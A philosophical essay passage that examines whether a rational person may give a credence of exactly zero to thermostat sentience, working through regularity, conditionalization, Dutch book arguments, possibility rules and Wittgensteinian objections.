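Cold radiators could never convince someone who had started with a credence of 0 in the broken wire, and the same holds for any other hypothesis. Let S again be the claim that a given thermostat is sentient, and let E now be any piece of evidence. Conditionalizing on E gives

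P(S given E) = P(S and E) ÷ P(E).

P(S and E) is never more than P(S), because S and E cannot both be true unless S is true. So if P(S) is 0 and P(E) is above 0, P(S given E) is also 0, whatever E is.

Uncertain evidence doesn't raise a credence of zero either. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for someone who glimpses a dial in bad light and becomes more confident of one reading without being sure of it. She multiplies her old credence in S given each reading by her new credence in that reading, then adds up the results. If every reading had positive credence beforehand and S had none, every term in the sum is 0, so her new credence in S is also 0.

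Evidence can substantially raise even a very small positive credence. The odds of S are the credence in S divided by the credence that S is false. Conditionalizing multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if S is true divided by its probability if S is false. A credence of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to odds of 1 to 999,999. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10⁴ raises the odds to about 1 to 100, or a credence of about 1%. A second, independent finding of the same strength raises them to about 100 to 1, or a credence of about 99%.

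| Starting credence | After one finding | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | about 1% | about 99% | within 10⁻¹⁰ of certainty |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁷ | about 91% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lewis gave two reasons for requiring regularity. One was convenience. He wanted credence in A given B to be defined for every B that is true in at least one possible world, and calculating it means dividing by the credence in B, which therefore can't be zero. The other was that a person who starts with an irregular credence function and learns by conditionalizing will "stubbornly refuse to believe" some propositions whatever the evidence for them.

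His requirement applies only to initial credences, the ones a person would have before any evidence. Later zeros are unavoidable, because when someone learns for certain that her radiators are cold, her credence that they are warm goes to 0. Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, thinks this counts against regularity. Rational credences should stay rational when they are updated rationally, yet the first thing she learns for certain makes her credences irregular. He concludes that regularity cannot be a requirement on rational credences as such.

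Earman's point shows that a rational person can have some credences of zero, but it doesn't justify a credence of zero in thermostat sentience. Someone who starts with P(S) above 0 and conditionalizes on evidence E can reach 0 only if P(S and E) is 0. If she started with regular credences, P(S and E) is 0 only when E is incompatible with S. What people have observed about thermostats is compatible with there being something it is like to be one. A person who always conditionalizes and now has a credence of 0 in S must therefore have had it from the start.

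### What evidence could there be?

The learning argument is most persuasive for hypotheses that people can test, and thermostat sentience is not obviously one of them. Engineers already know how thermostats behave, and the rival theories of consciousness all predict the same behaviour. Any observation of the device alone will therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and leave any credence in its sentience roughly unchanged.

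Evidence could still come from experiments on people, who can report their experiences. Such experiments might strongly support a theory that also implies that thermostats feel something. But a weaker version of the theory, restricted to brains, would predict the same results.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Someone has a credence of 0.001 in the strong version, which implies that thermostats are sentient, 0.099 in the weak version, and 0.9 in rival theories that exclude sentient thermostats. An experiment gives a result 100 times as probable on either version as on the rivals. Multiplying the first two credences by 100 gives 0.1 and 9.9, and the three figures now add up to 10.9. Dividing by that total gives

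P(strong version given the result) = 0.1 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 0.009.

An experiment that involved no thermostats has raised her credence in thermostat sentience about ninefold. However, it favored neither version over the other, so the weak one is still 99 times as probable as the strong one. Further experiments of this kind could never raise her credence in thermostat sentience above 1%. An argument that the restriction to brains is arbitrary might do so, but conditionalization is a rule for learning evidence, and it is not obvious how it would apply to learning an argument.

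So the learning argument applies to thermostats, though less strongly than to the composition of the moon. Someone who starts at 0 will not change her credence after the experiment, and it seems a mistake to ignore a result that ought to make her slightly less sure.

If even this indirect evidence were impossible, P(S given E) would equal P(S) for every E that anyone could obtain. No one's credence in S would then change, whether it started at 0, 10⁻⁶ or one half, so the learning argument would give no reason to avoid 0.

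### How much does the learning argument prove?

Pruss separates a technical argument for regularity from an epistemological one. The technical argument is that nothing should have probability zero, because conditionalizing on something with probability zero makes no good sense. Pruss replies that this covers only propositions on which someone might actually conditionalize. A multimeter's apparent reading of 3.1 volts could be evidence for beings like us, but the truth of the theory of relativity could not, because nobody simply observes it. The technical argument therefore gives no reason to keep the probability of relativity above zero. The same applies to thermostat sentience, which people do not observe directly either.

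The epistemological argument is that a credence of zero stays at zero whatever evidence comes in. Pruss points out that this is guaranteed only if the evidence has positive probability, so the argument depends on the technical one. He then argues that it proves more than its defenders want. If relativity must start above zero because people should be able to confirm it, they should presumably be able to confirm it before the heat death of the universe, and perhaps within a lifetime. A human brain can distinguish only finitely many perceptual states, and each observation takes time, so a starting credence of, say, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ might prevent confirmation just as 0 would. The argument therefore requires a positive lower limit on the credence, which regularity does not supply.

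The 25 findings with a likelihood ratio of 10⁴ in the table above would raise even 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to about one half only if they were independent, and real findings can share a flaw. Suppose that, if S is false, there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw that would produce all the same results. The results then have a probability of at least 10⁻⁹ if S is false, so their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10⁹, however many there are. A credence that started at 10⁻¹⁵ could not rise above about 10⁻⁶. Consciousness research is especially exposed to this problem, because every experiment relies on assumptions about which reports or behaviours indicate experience.

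Pruss accepts that people need not be able to confirm every contingent proposition. His exception is the claim that 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ fair and independent coin tosses have occurred over the life of the universe and all came up heads. If thermostat sentience is like relativity, a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is as objectionable as 0. If it is like the coin tosses, the learning argument rules out neither credence. Regularity forbids 0 but allows any positive credence, and it is hard to find a reading of the learning argument that does the same. This matters for swamping, because a credence high enough to respond to feasible evidence may also be high enough for 10¹² devices to outweigh a person.

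### Could someone come back from zero?

The permanence of zero depends partly on defining conditional probability as a ratio. Some philosophers, following Karl Popper, treat conditional probability as basic instead. On this view, a person has a credence in A given B for every possible B, even one to which she gives a credence of 0. If she learns such a B, she adopts the credences she already had given B, so a hypothesis that started at 0 may end up well above 0.

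This gives less help than it seems to. The usual versions keep the multiplication rule,

P(S and E) = P(E) × P(S given E).

If P(S) is 0, the left side is 0. If P(E) is positive, P(S given E) must then be 0, as before. Only evidence that had a credence of 0 can raise the credence in S above 0, and evidence about thermostats is hardly ever like that. If a householder heard her thermostat complain of the cold in clear English, she would be astonished, but she should already have given some tiny credence to hearing such a thing, if only because people play practical jokes. If her credence in thermostat sentience was 0 before she heard the complaint, it would still be 0 afterward.

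Earman doubts that the method is satisfactory even when it works. After the person learns B, she has no credences conditional on anything incompatible with B. If B later turns out to be wrong, she again lacks the conditional credences she needs to update. She can choose a new and complete set, but many sets will fit her present opinions, and the theory doesn't determine which she should choose. Earman calls the instruction to pick one "empty advice", because the person wanted to know how to revise her opinions.

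Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, thinks people escape from zeros more simply, by not always conditionalizing. A poker player considers the 52 standard cards and in effect gives probability 0 to an opponent's holding an "earl of quills". If the opponent lays one on the table, the player drops the model and makes another. Greco argues that for people who cannot foresee every possibility, open-mindedness means being ready to do this. This weakens the learning argument considerably, since that argument assumed a zero lasts forever, and a certainty people can give up is much less objectionable. But the poker player never thought about the earl of quills, whereas someone who gives thermostat sentience zero credence has thought about it and rejected it.

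### A bet with nothing to win

The betting argument does not depend on future evidence. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to a person by her own credences, that together guarantee her a loss. Avoiding Dutch books is a standard reason for having credences that obey the probability axioms. In a weak Dutch book, the bets are also acceptable to her, but taken together she loses in at least one possible outcome and gains in none. Her credences are strictly coherent if they leave her open to neither kind of Dutch book.

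Pettigrew's *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* starts from a principle he names after Ramsey. If a ticket pays a prize when a proposition is true, someone whose credence in the proposition is p may buy or sell the ticket for p times the prize.

Consider a ticket that pays its holder £1,000 if the thermostat in the hall is sentient. A person with a credence of 10⁻⁶ may sell it for a tenth of a penny. She will almost certainly keep that sum, and in return she takes on a tiny risk. A person with a credence of 0 may sell it for nothing:

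| | The thermostat is sentient | The thermostat is not sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the ticket for £0 | −£1,000 | £0 |
| Refuse to sell | £0 | £0 |

Refusing is at least as good as selling in both columns and better in one, which decision theorists call weak dominance. According to the argument, her credence is irrational because it permits her to choose the dominated option. Pettigrew calls this an "almost-Dutch Book" argument because selling exposes her to a possible loss, with no possible gain to make up for it, rather than a certain loss.

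Pettigrew also extends the argument to zero credences that are implied but never stated. Suppose someone has never considered whether thermostats are sentient, but has credence 0.001 that they have experiences and the same credence that they have only neutral experiences. Together, these imply zero credence that thermostats have any experience that feels good or bad. Her credences permit her to sell, for £10, a ticket that pays £10,000 if thermostats have experiences, and to buy, for £10, a ticket that pays £10,000 if they have only neutral ones. If thermostats have no experiences, or only neutral ones, she breaks even. If any of their experiences feels good or bad, she loses £10,000. Pettigrew proves that anyone whose credences cannot be extended to a regular set faces some combination of bets like this. The argument therefore applies to people who allow that a thermostat might have experiences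 but are certain that none would be pleasant or unpleasant.

Tang finds a gap in Shimony's original version of the argument. A person can lose a bet because of her certainty only if she is both certain of something and wrong about it in the same possible situation. Nobody can lose a bet on her own existence this way, even though she might never have existed. Tang repairs the argument by applying it only where such an error is possible. If thermostat sentience is possible at all, the repaired argument still applies to it, because someone could be certain that thermostats feel nothing and be wrong.

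Earman's objection is stronger. In an ordinary Dutch book, the victim can see from her own point of view that she will lose whatever happens. In the weak version, she loses only in a situation to which she gives no credence, so she has no reason to worry about it. The free ticket will look foolish only to someone who already thinks that a remote possibility deserves a little credence. The argument seems to assume that the losing situation matters, which she denies.

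### If nobody can settle the bet

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that a "sure loss" has to mean a loss if the bets are in fact placed and settled. This raises a further problem for bets on thermostats, because no test would satisfy both parties that a thermostat was or was not sentient. A sensible seller might think that nobody will ever collect on such a bet, whatever the truth.

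Defenders of Dutch book arguments often reply that the money doesn't matter. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) quotes a later paper in which Lewis says that such a book reveals contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. On that interpretation the bets need not be practical, and we can imagine an infallible referee who settles them. This works well for ordinary Dutch books, since someone who gives a credence of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has a confused view of the weather even if she never gambles.

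The betting argument gives a person little reason to raise her credence in thermostat sentience above zero. If the argument is about losing money, it needs a bet that somebody can settle, and nobody can settle a bet on whether thermostats are sentient. If it is about inconsistent opinions, the bet need not be settled, but a credence of zero involves no inconsistency. A person with zero credence would give away a ticket that pays out if thermostats are sentient, and would also pay £0 for it, so she values it the same whether buying or selling. According to Earman, irregular credences reveal no structural incoherence comparable to the one in an ordinary Dutch book.

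### A precaution that costs nothing

A decision about the thermostat itself doesn't need a referee, because if the thermostat suffers, it does so whether or not anyone finds out.

A hypothetical engineer is setting a controller for a house that will stand empty with the boiler disconnected. She can leave the device in its "too cold" state or its "OK" state, with the same effort and the same effect on everyone else. She supposes that, if the device is sentient, the first state would feel bad to it and the second neutral. If w is the harm of the bad feeling and p is her credence that the device is sentient, choosing "too cold" has an expected harm of p × w, and choosing "OK" has an expected harm of 0.

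For any p above 0, she should choose "OK". If p is 0, the two options tie, and expected utility theory permits either. Yet choosing "OK" might prevent harm and can't cause any. Many people will feel that this gives her a reason to choose it, which a credence of 0 makes her overlook.

She might keep her zero credence and still choose "OK". Alan Hájek has suggested that when two options tie in expected utility, the theory should not settle the choice, and dominance may break the tie. Kosonen shows that this conflicts with Continuity, an axiom used to derive standard versions of expected utility theory. According to Continuity, if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

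Kosonen's example uses an endless run of coin tosses, but her reasoning also applies to the controllers. Suppose option X spares ten of them a bad feeling if they are sentient, Y spares one, and Z spares none and costs the engineer a penny. With dominance as the tiebreaker, X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. A gamble gives Z with probability q and X otherwise. Because the engineer's credence in sentience is 0, sparing the devices adds nothing to expected utility, so the gamble is worth −q pennies and Y is worth 0. Y is therefore better than any such gamble, even if q is one in a billion.

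How serious this problem is depends on how committed one is to the axiom. The engineer who violates it considers the feelings of thermostats only when nothing else is at stake. This is a fairly natural policy, and some people would consider it about right.

A bigger problem with the example is that it assumes "too cold" would feel bad. Nobody knows which states of a sentient thermostat would be unpleasant. A defender of regularity who insists on counting every possibility must also count a thermostat that enjoys being "too cold" and hates being "OK". Neither setting is then at least as good as the other in every possible state, so the engineer can't use dominance to choose between them. To choose sensibly, she would have to ask which feeling is more likely if the device is sentient. She can do this in the usual way if her credence in sentience is positive, but with a credence of 0 she needs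 the kind of basic conditional credences that Popper's followers use.

Real precautions also take some effort, even if only the second needed to turn a lever. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁵, and a stake one thousandth as large as a human's, sparing a single thermostat has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁸ of a human stake, which hardly justifies spending that second. For one device, someone with this credence and someone with a credence of 0 will therefore act the same way unless the options are otherwise exactly equal. The effortless precaution shows that zero and almost zero are different attitudes, but it is weak evidence that zero is the wrong one.

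### Certainty and the strength of the evidence

Bets and precautions may also be the wrong kind of reason for changing a credence. Kosonen considers people who would assign probability 0 to certain troublesome gambles to escape a paradox, and replies that probabilities should respond only to evidence and other epistemic reasons. By that standard, nobody should adopt a credence of 0 in thermostat sentience because they dislike the swamping calculation, or abandon it merely to avoid giving away a ticket.

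The remaining argument in Tang's list is based only on evidence. The stronger someone's evidence is, the higher her credence should be, and a credence of 1 requires incontrovertible evidence. Our evidence for things that could be false is never that good, so a credence of 1 in them is always too high. Tang's example is the claim that no asteroid collided with the Earth in 400 BCE. We have good evidence for it, but not enough to rule out a mistake.

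Thermostats have no nerves, make no reports and do nothing flexible, and a bending coil and a magnet explain everything the older ones do. These facts should make anyone very confident that thermostats feel nothing, but they do not settle the matter. If Chalmers's law is true, a thermostat's experiences are a further aspect of its three physical states, so it could have them even if the mechanical explanation has no gaps. The lack of nerves rules out sentience only if sentience requires nerves, and the evidence that it does comes from animals.

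Even if there is no evidence that thermostats are sentient, a rational person shouldn't give that claim, S, a credence of 0. Credences in S and in its falsehood have to add up to 1, so a person with credence 0 in S has credence 1 that S is false, and she would need incontrovertible evidence for that. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair lottery has no evidence that it will win, but it would be a mistake for her to be certain that it will lose.

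Some truths about the world may deserve a credence of 1. Tang mentions a person's own existence, and the fact that she is experiencing blackness at the moment she experiences it. The insentience of thermostats is unlike either of these. Even if a person cannot be wrong about her own current experience, this gives her no special access to the absence of experience in something else.

A rational person's own fallibility also counts against certainty. Greco quotes David Christensen's example of a man who has never made a mistake in balancing his chequebook. His record doesn't entitle him to be certain that he never will, and while a mistake is possible, it is hard to see how he can be certain that he hasn't just made one. His sums could at least be audited, whereas nobody has ever been able to check human judgements about which simple devices have feelings, so we don't even have a good record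 to appeal to.

One difficulty is that the standard account of learning breaks the same rule. A woman who touches a radiator and conditionalizes on its being cold gives that proposition a credence of 1, although her sense of touch is fallible. A strict defender of the evidence argument has to say that nobody learns anything with certainty and that people should update by Jeffrey's rule. Earman grants that someone might hold this view but says it needs an argument, and he jokes that it would have us make all our observations "by dim, flickering candle light". If touching a radiator can justify a credence of 1, then a credence of 1 does not require incontrovertible evidence.

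Even so, relaxing the standard for radiators does not obviously help with thermostats. The woman is certain of something she has just felt with her hand, but people infer, rather than observe, that a thermostat feels nothing. They rely on how the device works and on a view about what feelings require, and the evidence for any such view is much weaker than the evidence of touch. A rule that allowed a credence of 1 here would have to allow it for many ordinary inferences, including the one about the asteroid.

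This makes the evidence argument the hardest of the three to avoid for thermostats. It needs no future experiment or referee, and it applies even to someone who will never make a decision about a thermostat. But it implies only that she should be less than certain. It gives no reason to prefer a credence of one in a million to one in 10¹⁰⁰, and with 10¹² devices to consider, those two credences lead to very different decisions.

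## In what sense is thermostat sentience possible?

In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek treats regularity as a schema, "if X is possible, then the probability of X is positive". Defenders of regularity have meant different things by "possible", and each sense gives a different rule. The rules differ on whether credence in thermostat sentience may rationally be zero.

### A family of rules

Shimony, Kemeny and Carnap had logical possibility in mind. In the narrow sense, a claim is logically possible if the laws of classical logic do not rule it out. Those laws contain nothing about heat or pain, so they don't rule out thermostat sentience. They also don't rule out a great many absurdities, such as Hájek's example, "Clinton is the number 17". Anyone who understands that claim can see that it is false, and Hájek thinks a rational person may give it a credence of 0.

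In a wider sense, called a priori possibility, a claim is possible if nobody could rule it out by thought alone. Arithmetic and the meanings of words can rule out claims in this sense, as logic can, so Clinton cannot be a number and a bachelor cannot be married. Cromwell's rule also needs this sense, because Lindley's exception is meant to cover sums such as 2 + 2 = 4.

Lewis meant metaphysical possibility, or what could really have been so. Tang uses "water is H₂O" to show how this may differ from a priori possibility. Arguably nothing with another composition would have been water, so water had to be H₂O, but chemists could not have discovered this by reasoning alone. Robert Stalnaker's version of regularity uses epistemic possibility, meaning whatever is compatible with what a person knows. Hájek thinks the most plausible version uses doxastic possibility, meaning whatever is compatible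 with what a person believes, or whatever she is not certain is false. He argues that even this version fails, because of cases with infinitely many outcomes.

Tang tests these rules on claims where it seems clear whether a person may be certain. My own existence is not logically or metaphysically necessary, so the logical and metaphysical rules both forbid me to be certain of it. Both also imply that an omniscient God would be irrational, since God would be certain of every contingent truth. The metaphysical rule is too lenient about the claim that water is H2O. It allows certainty about this claim, but people learned it by experiment, and defenders of regularity would want an open mind about it. The epistemic and doxastic rules are more lenient still. The epistemic rule allows us to be certain that no asteroid collided with the Earth in 400 BCE if we know it, and the doxastic rule allows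 this even if we merely believe it.

Tang's own version is about possible mistakes. A person should be certain of p only if it is a priori impossible for her to be certain of p and wrong about it. In symbols,

Cr(p) = 1 only if p is true in every a priori possibility in which Cr(p) = 1.

A person who is certain that she exists cannot be wrong, so this rule permits her to be certain. It also permits God to be certain, for a similar reason. But a person could be certain about the asteroid or the composition of water and be wrong.

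| May a person be certain that... | Narrow logical rule | Metaphysical rule | Epistemic rule | Doxastic rule | Tang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all bachelors are unmarried? | No | Yes | If she knows it | If she believes it | Yes |
| she exists? | No | No | If she knows it | If she believes it | Yes |
| water is H₂O? | No | Yes | If she knows it | If she believes it | No |
| no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE? | No | No | If she knows it | If she believes it | No |
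| thermostats feel nothing? | No | If it is necessary | If she knows it | If she believes it | If it is true a priori |

### If truths about consciousness are necessary

Many physicalists think that pain is some physical or functional state, just as water is H₂O. If they are right, then in every possible world, all and only the things in that state are in pain. Some facts about a particular thermostat are still contingent, since it might have had a mouse trapped inside it. But suppose we have a complete description of an ordinary thermostat with no mouse inside. On this view, the claim that a device of exactly that kind is sentient is either true in every possible world or true in none.

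The metaphysical rule then permits a credence of 0 if the claim is true in no possible world and forbids it if the claim is true in all of them, but nobody can tell which is the case. If one person gives thermostat sentience a credence of 0 and another gives it a credence of 1, one of them has broken the rule and the other has obeyed it. They can't find out which of them broke it without first settling whether thermostats are sentient.

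Lewis's way of representing propositions makes this worse. He treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds where it is true, so an impossible proposition is the empty set, ∅. Adding nothing to a set p leaves p as it was, and the probability axioms therefore give

P(p) = P(p) + P(∅), so P(∅) = 0.

The possibilities over which people spread their credences must include some that are metaphysically impossible. Otherwise, a chemist who was half convinced that water was H₂O, and still waiting for the analysis, would have been incoherent, when she was plainly being sensible. A credence of 10⁻⁶ in thermostat sentience would likewise break the probability axioms if thermostat sentience is metaphysically impossible, and so would any credence below 1 if it is necessary. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, says that the possibilities representing a person's uncertainty may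 include things that are metaphysically impossible or perhaps even contradictory.

Truths about which systems are conscious may not be necessary. *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (Searle 1997), a review of Chalmers's book, describes property dualists as holding that "mental" and "physical" name different kinds of properties. Chalmers is a dualist of this sort, and thinks the laws connecting the two could have been different. On his view, there is a possible world where thermostats feel something, even if ours do not. The metaphysical rule would then forbid a credence of zero. So a dualist and a physicalist who both doubt that thermostats feel anything may face different rules because one of them is wrong about dualism.

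*Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* bases its biological case against conscious machines on experiments and the study of animal behaviour. If machine consciousness is impossible, it is impossible much as water that is not H₂O is impossible, but Tang's rule still forbids certainty that it is. This seems right, because when people can discover a necessary truth only from evidence, they should be no more confident in it than the evidence they have supports, even though it could not have been otherwise.

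### What a person knows or believes

Under the epistemic rule, a credence of 0 in thermostat sentience is acceptable only for someone who knows that thermostats feel nothing. Most people would say they know this, just as they would say they know there was no asteroid. The rule presupposes that such knowledge can justify certainty, which is a separate question. Tang considers a stricter rule, which requires the knowledge to be a priori. That rule forbids certainty that there was no asteroid, but it also forbids a person to be certain that she is experiencing blackness while she is experiencing it, since she does not know this independently of experience.

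The doxastic rule forbids zero credence only for people who are unsure. A plumber who has never doubted that thermostats feel nothing may therefore give thermostat sentience a credence of 0, whether or not he has good reasons. The rule doesn't permit this for Chalmers, who has wondered what it is like to be a thermostat.

Even this undemanding rule can become impossible to break. Tang points out that this happens if believing something is just having a high enough credence in it, because anyone with a credence of 1 in a claim then already believes it. It also happens if a doxastic possibility is whatever one's credences of 1 leave open. Easwaran avoids this by treating certainty as separate from numerical credence. A person may have a credence of 0 in a claim only if she is certain that it is false, and believing that it is false does not make her certain.

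On that reading, someone who tells a philosopher that she can't strictly rule out thermostat sentience must give it a credence above zero unless she sincerely takes the concession back. But the rule doesn't cover whether she should have made the concession, so we can't use it to decide whether the plumber is being reasonable or dogmatic. Tang's rule is more useful here because it depends on whether a mistake is possible, which a person can at least investigate.

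### Is "this thermostat is in pain" confused?

Cromwell's rule and Tang's rule both permit zero credence in thermostat sentience if one can see a priori that a thermostat could not feel anything. The strongest argument that one can see this is that "this thermostat is in pain" could no more be true than "Clinton is the number 17".

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein holds that we can say that something has sensations, or is conscious or unconscious, only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. He asks the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and remarks, "One might as well ascribe it to a number!" The difficulty of ascribing sensations vanishes, he says, when we look at a wriggling fly. He also denies that "a machine cannot think" is an empirical statement.

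Wittgenstein thinks the connection between pain and behaviour is closer than that between a fact and the evidence for it. This challenges the reply that a thermostat could be in pain without showing it because behaviour is only evidence of pain. If people never groaned or grimaced, nobody could teach a child the word "toothache". If nothing guides our use of the word, it is unclear what we are claiming when we apply it. He compares talk of a stove in pain with saying that it is 5 o'clock on the sun. We tell the time of day by where the sun stands in the sky, so the words have no established use there. One can picture a grandfather clock on the sun with its hands at 5, but this does not explain what would make it 5 o'clock.

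A thermostat is in much the same position as the stove. It clicks when the room gets cold, but it doesn't flinch or nurse an injury. Wittgenstein doesn't think it helps to insist that the thermostat must either be in pain or not, because we would then have a picture of two alternatives without knowing how to apply it.

This argument has an advantage over the scientific theories that exclude thermostats, because it doesn't depend on evidence about brains. It also explains why the idea strikes many people as more silly than unlikely. It is less clear that the argument supports a credence of 0. If "this thermostat is in pain" is false a priori, 0 is the right credence. If it is nonsense, so is "this thermostat is not in pain", and nobody can be certain of that sentence either. Wittgenstein himself asks whether it is false or nonsensical to say that a pot talks, and warns that the matter is not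 simple.

The Wittgenstein scholar P. M. S. Hacker makes a related point about a person's own pain in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*. He says that when it makes no sense to doubt something, it makes no sense to be certain of it either, because there is no doubt for the certainty to exclude. If the same goes for thermostats, a Wittgensteinian should have no credence in their sentience, not a credence of 0. The two may have the same effect on the swamping calculation, since a meaningless sentence contributes nothing to an expected value. But she has to show that the sentence is meaningless rather than just decline to name a number, because Hájek counts a missing credence in a live possibility as a breach of regularity, just like a credence of 0.

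Hacker also objects to asking what it is like to be something, which is how Chalmers raised the matter of thermostats. If we ask what it is like for a teenager to win at Wimbledon, the answer may be "overwhelming". Hacker's point is that winning then *is* overwhelming for her, but there isn't something that it is *like*. The question also requires a contrast, such as between a teenager's winning and an older player's. "What is it like for a bat to be a bat?" has no such contrast, since nothing else could be a bat. Hacker concludes that there isn't anything it is like to be a bat, or even a human being.

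If that argument works, it shows that Chalmers's wording is faulty, but it doesn't rule out thermostat sentience, because it applies equally to human beings, who Hacker agrees have experiences and enjoy some of them. One can ask whether a thermostat enjoys or dislikes anything without using the phrase "what it is like". Hacker would reply that only sentient creatures enjoy or dislike anything, which is true but doesn't tell us which things are sentient. Any a priori case against thermostat sentience therefore has to rest on the earlier point about behaviour.

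### Trying to imagine it

A defender of regularity can reply to the charge of confusion that we seem to understand the claim well enough to imagine it being true. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers describes a traumatised creature that can distinguish only hot from cold. It would still have experience, though of an extremely simple kind. If we can conceive of that, perhaps we can conceive of a thermostat with equally simple experience.

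Chalmers then looks for something in the notion of experience that would exclude the thermostat, and finds no requirement that goes much beyond distinguishing things and using the distinctions to control behaviour, which a thermostat does. The ability to report can't be required, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences they can't report. The ability to think about one's experiences doesn't seem to be required either, since we can apparently see things at the edge of our vision without thinking about seeing them. Complexity might matter, but only because of something else it makes possible, and it is hard to say what. In his reply to Searle in The New York Review of Books, Chalmers says there is no knockdown argument against panpsychism. He complains that Searle calls the view absurd but says only that a conscious system needs the right "causal powers", which turn out to be the power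 to produce consciousness.

In the example of the creature, we imagine an injured animal, which presumably shivers and moves towards the fire. We are then supposed to keep its experience but replace the animal with a metal coil. Wittgenstein would object to that replacement. He asks whether one could imagine a stone's having consciousness, and suggests that if someone can, this may merely show that such "image-mongery" is of no interest. People can also form vivid pictures to go with a false theorem. Being able to imagine a thermostat in pain is therefore weak evidence that the description makes sense.

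But even weak evidence can make a credence of zero hard to defend. Anyone who claims to be certain that thermostats feel nothing has to show that the opposite claim is confused or false, while Chalmers only has to show that nobody has done so. Wittgenstein's condition doesn't settle this, because it is unclear how closely something must resemble a human being to meet it. *'Only of a Living Human Being'* (2021), a chapter on his remark, describes television footage of a giant squid under threat, whose response immediately struck the author as fear. If something as unlike us as a squid can meet the condition, the limit lies somewhere beyond squids. A thermostat very plausibly falls outside it, but that is a judgement about how far to stretch a word, and it is much less secure than the judgement that Clinton is not a number.

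The way people learn a word may not determine everything it applies to. People learned the word "water" from what they could see and drink, but it also applies to vapour, which they can neither see nor drink. "Pain" might likewise refer to an inner state that can occur in things that show no sign of it. Wittgensteinians deny that words for sensations work like this. In Wittgenstein's illustration, everyone has a box that nobody else can look into, and everyone calls whatever is in their own box a "beetle". The public use of the word then doesn't depend on what is in the box, which might even be empty. Philosophers of language seriously dispute whether "pain" is like "water" or like "beetle", and a zero credence in thermostat sentience would require certainty about the answer.

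### Being unsure whether a claim is confused

A person can reasonably think that the charge of confusion is probably right. Let C be the claim that thermostat sentience is confused or false a priori. Counting nonsense as contributing nothing, her credence in sentience, S, is

P(S) = P(C) × 0 + (1 − P(C)) × P(S given that C is false).

Suppose she would otherwise have the credence of 0.000109 from the earlier example with three theories of consciousness. If she is 99% confident in C, her credence becomes

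0.01 × 0.000109 = 0.00000109,

or a little over one in a million. On the earlier figures for 10¹² devices, their expected stake is still 1,090 human stakes. To bring it below one human stake, she would have to think there was less than one chance in 109,000 that Wittgenstein's followers were wrong. Few people who have read the other side could honestly say that about a contested thesis in philosophy.

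A defender of zero might object that regularity is a rule about ideal rationality, and that an ideally rational person could settle C by thinking. She would then be certain that C was true or certain that it was false, and if it was true she would give S no credence. This is fair, but it doesn't permit the rest of us to be certain. Since 317 × 284 = 90,028 is true a priori, Tang's rule doesn't forbid anyone to be certain of it, even someone who has only guessed. That is because the rule says a person may be certain *only* if error is impossible, which leaves room for other requirements. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication should still doubt the answer, and nobody has yet done the corresponding work for thermostats in a way that satisfies everyone who checks it.

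However, disagreement alone can't rule out a credence of zero. Dialetheists believe that some contradictions are true. *Can a dialetheist stay regular?* argues that principles linking possibility to probability may force a dialetheist to give positive credence to true contradictions, with awkward results for her theory of probability. If the existence of dialetheists required everyone else to give true contradictions positive credence too, Lindley's exception for logical falsehoods would cover nothing. So it matters how good the argument for certainty is. Someone can follow the reasons for rejecting "2 + 2 = 5" to the end. With thermostats, the reasoning ends in a claim about how much behaviour the word "pain" requires, and competent speakers who understand that claim still disagree about it.

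### When there may be no fact to be right about

Everything so far assumes that there is a fact about whether thermostats feel. But "sentient" may be vague, like "bald", so that in some cases no hidden fact settles whether the word applies. If a thermostat were such a case, a credence of 10⁻⁶ in its sentience would be odd, because anyone who held it would be allowing a small chance of a further fact about the device when there is none to discover.

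The vagueness of the word "sentient" does not by itself justify zero credence that a thermostat is sentient. Vague words do have clear non-cases, and nobody has to keep a one-in-a-million credence that a man with a full head of visible, natural hair is bald. But we can be confident about him because we know that baldness depends on hair. People disagree about what sentience depends on, so we can't tell from the word's vagueness whether a thermostat is a clear non-case, a borderline case or, on Chalmers's unrestricted law, a simple case of experience.

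A more radical possibility is that calling a thermostat sentient is partly a choice. Reducing Suffering compares the question to asking when a part-human, part-animal creature becomes human, if one assumes that only humans matter. The creature has a mixture of features, and demanding a cut-off is the moral mistake. The same page quotes Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, who compare drawing a line around real mentality to arguing over whether a game is "still 'really' chess" when one player starts without a queen.

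Regularity does not limit degrees of concern, so on this view someone could decide not to care about thermostats at all. But if she gives them a very small weight, 10¹² devices can outweigh a human being as easily as they can with a very small credence. To avoid this, she would have to set the weight to exactly 0 or make the weights fall off fast enough.

There is a complication that does weaken the calculation. Imagine someone who is torn between counting a thermostat for a thousandth of a human and counting it for a millionth, and gives each option a credence of one half. Measured in humans, a thermostat's average weight is

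(0.001 + 0.000001) ÷ 2 = 0.0005005,

so about 2,000 thermostats count for one human. Measured in thermostats, a human's average weight is

(1,000 + 1,000,000) ÷ 2 = 500,500,

so it now takes 500,500 thermostats to match one human. The answer has changed by a factor of about 250 because of the choice of unit. This is a version of the two-envelopes problem, which Reducing Suffering thinks undermines wagers about bacteria and plants when the uncertainty is about moral weight. It doesn't arise in the same way for factual uncertainty. If there is a fact about whether thermostats feel, and a settled view of how much it would matter, the swamping calculation has a definite answer.

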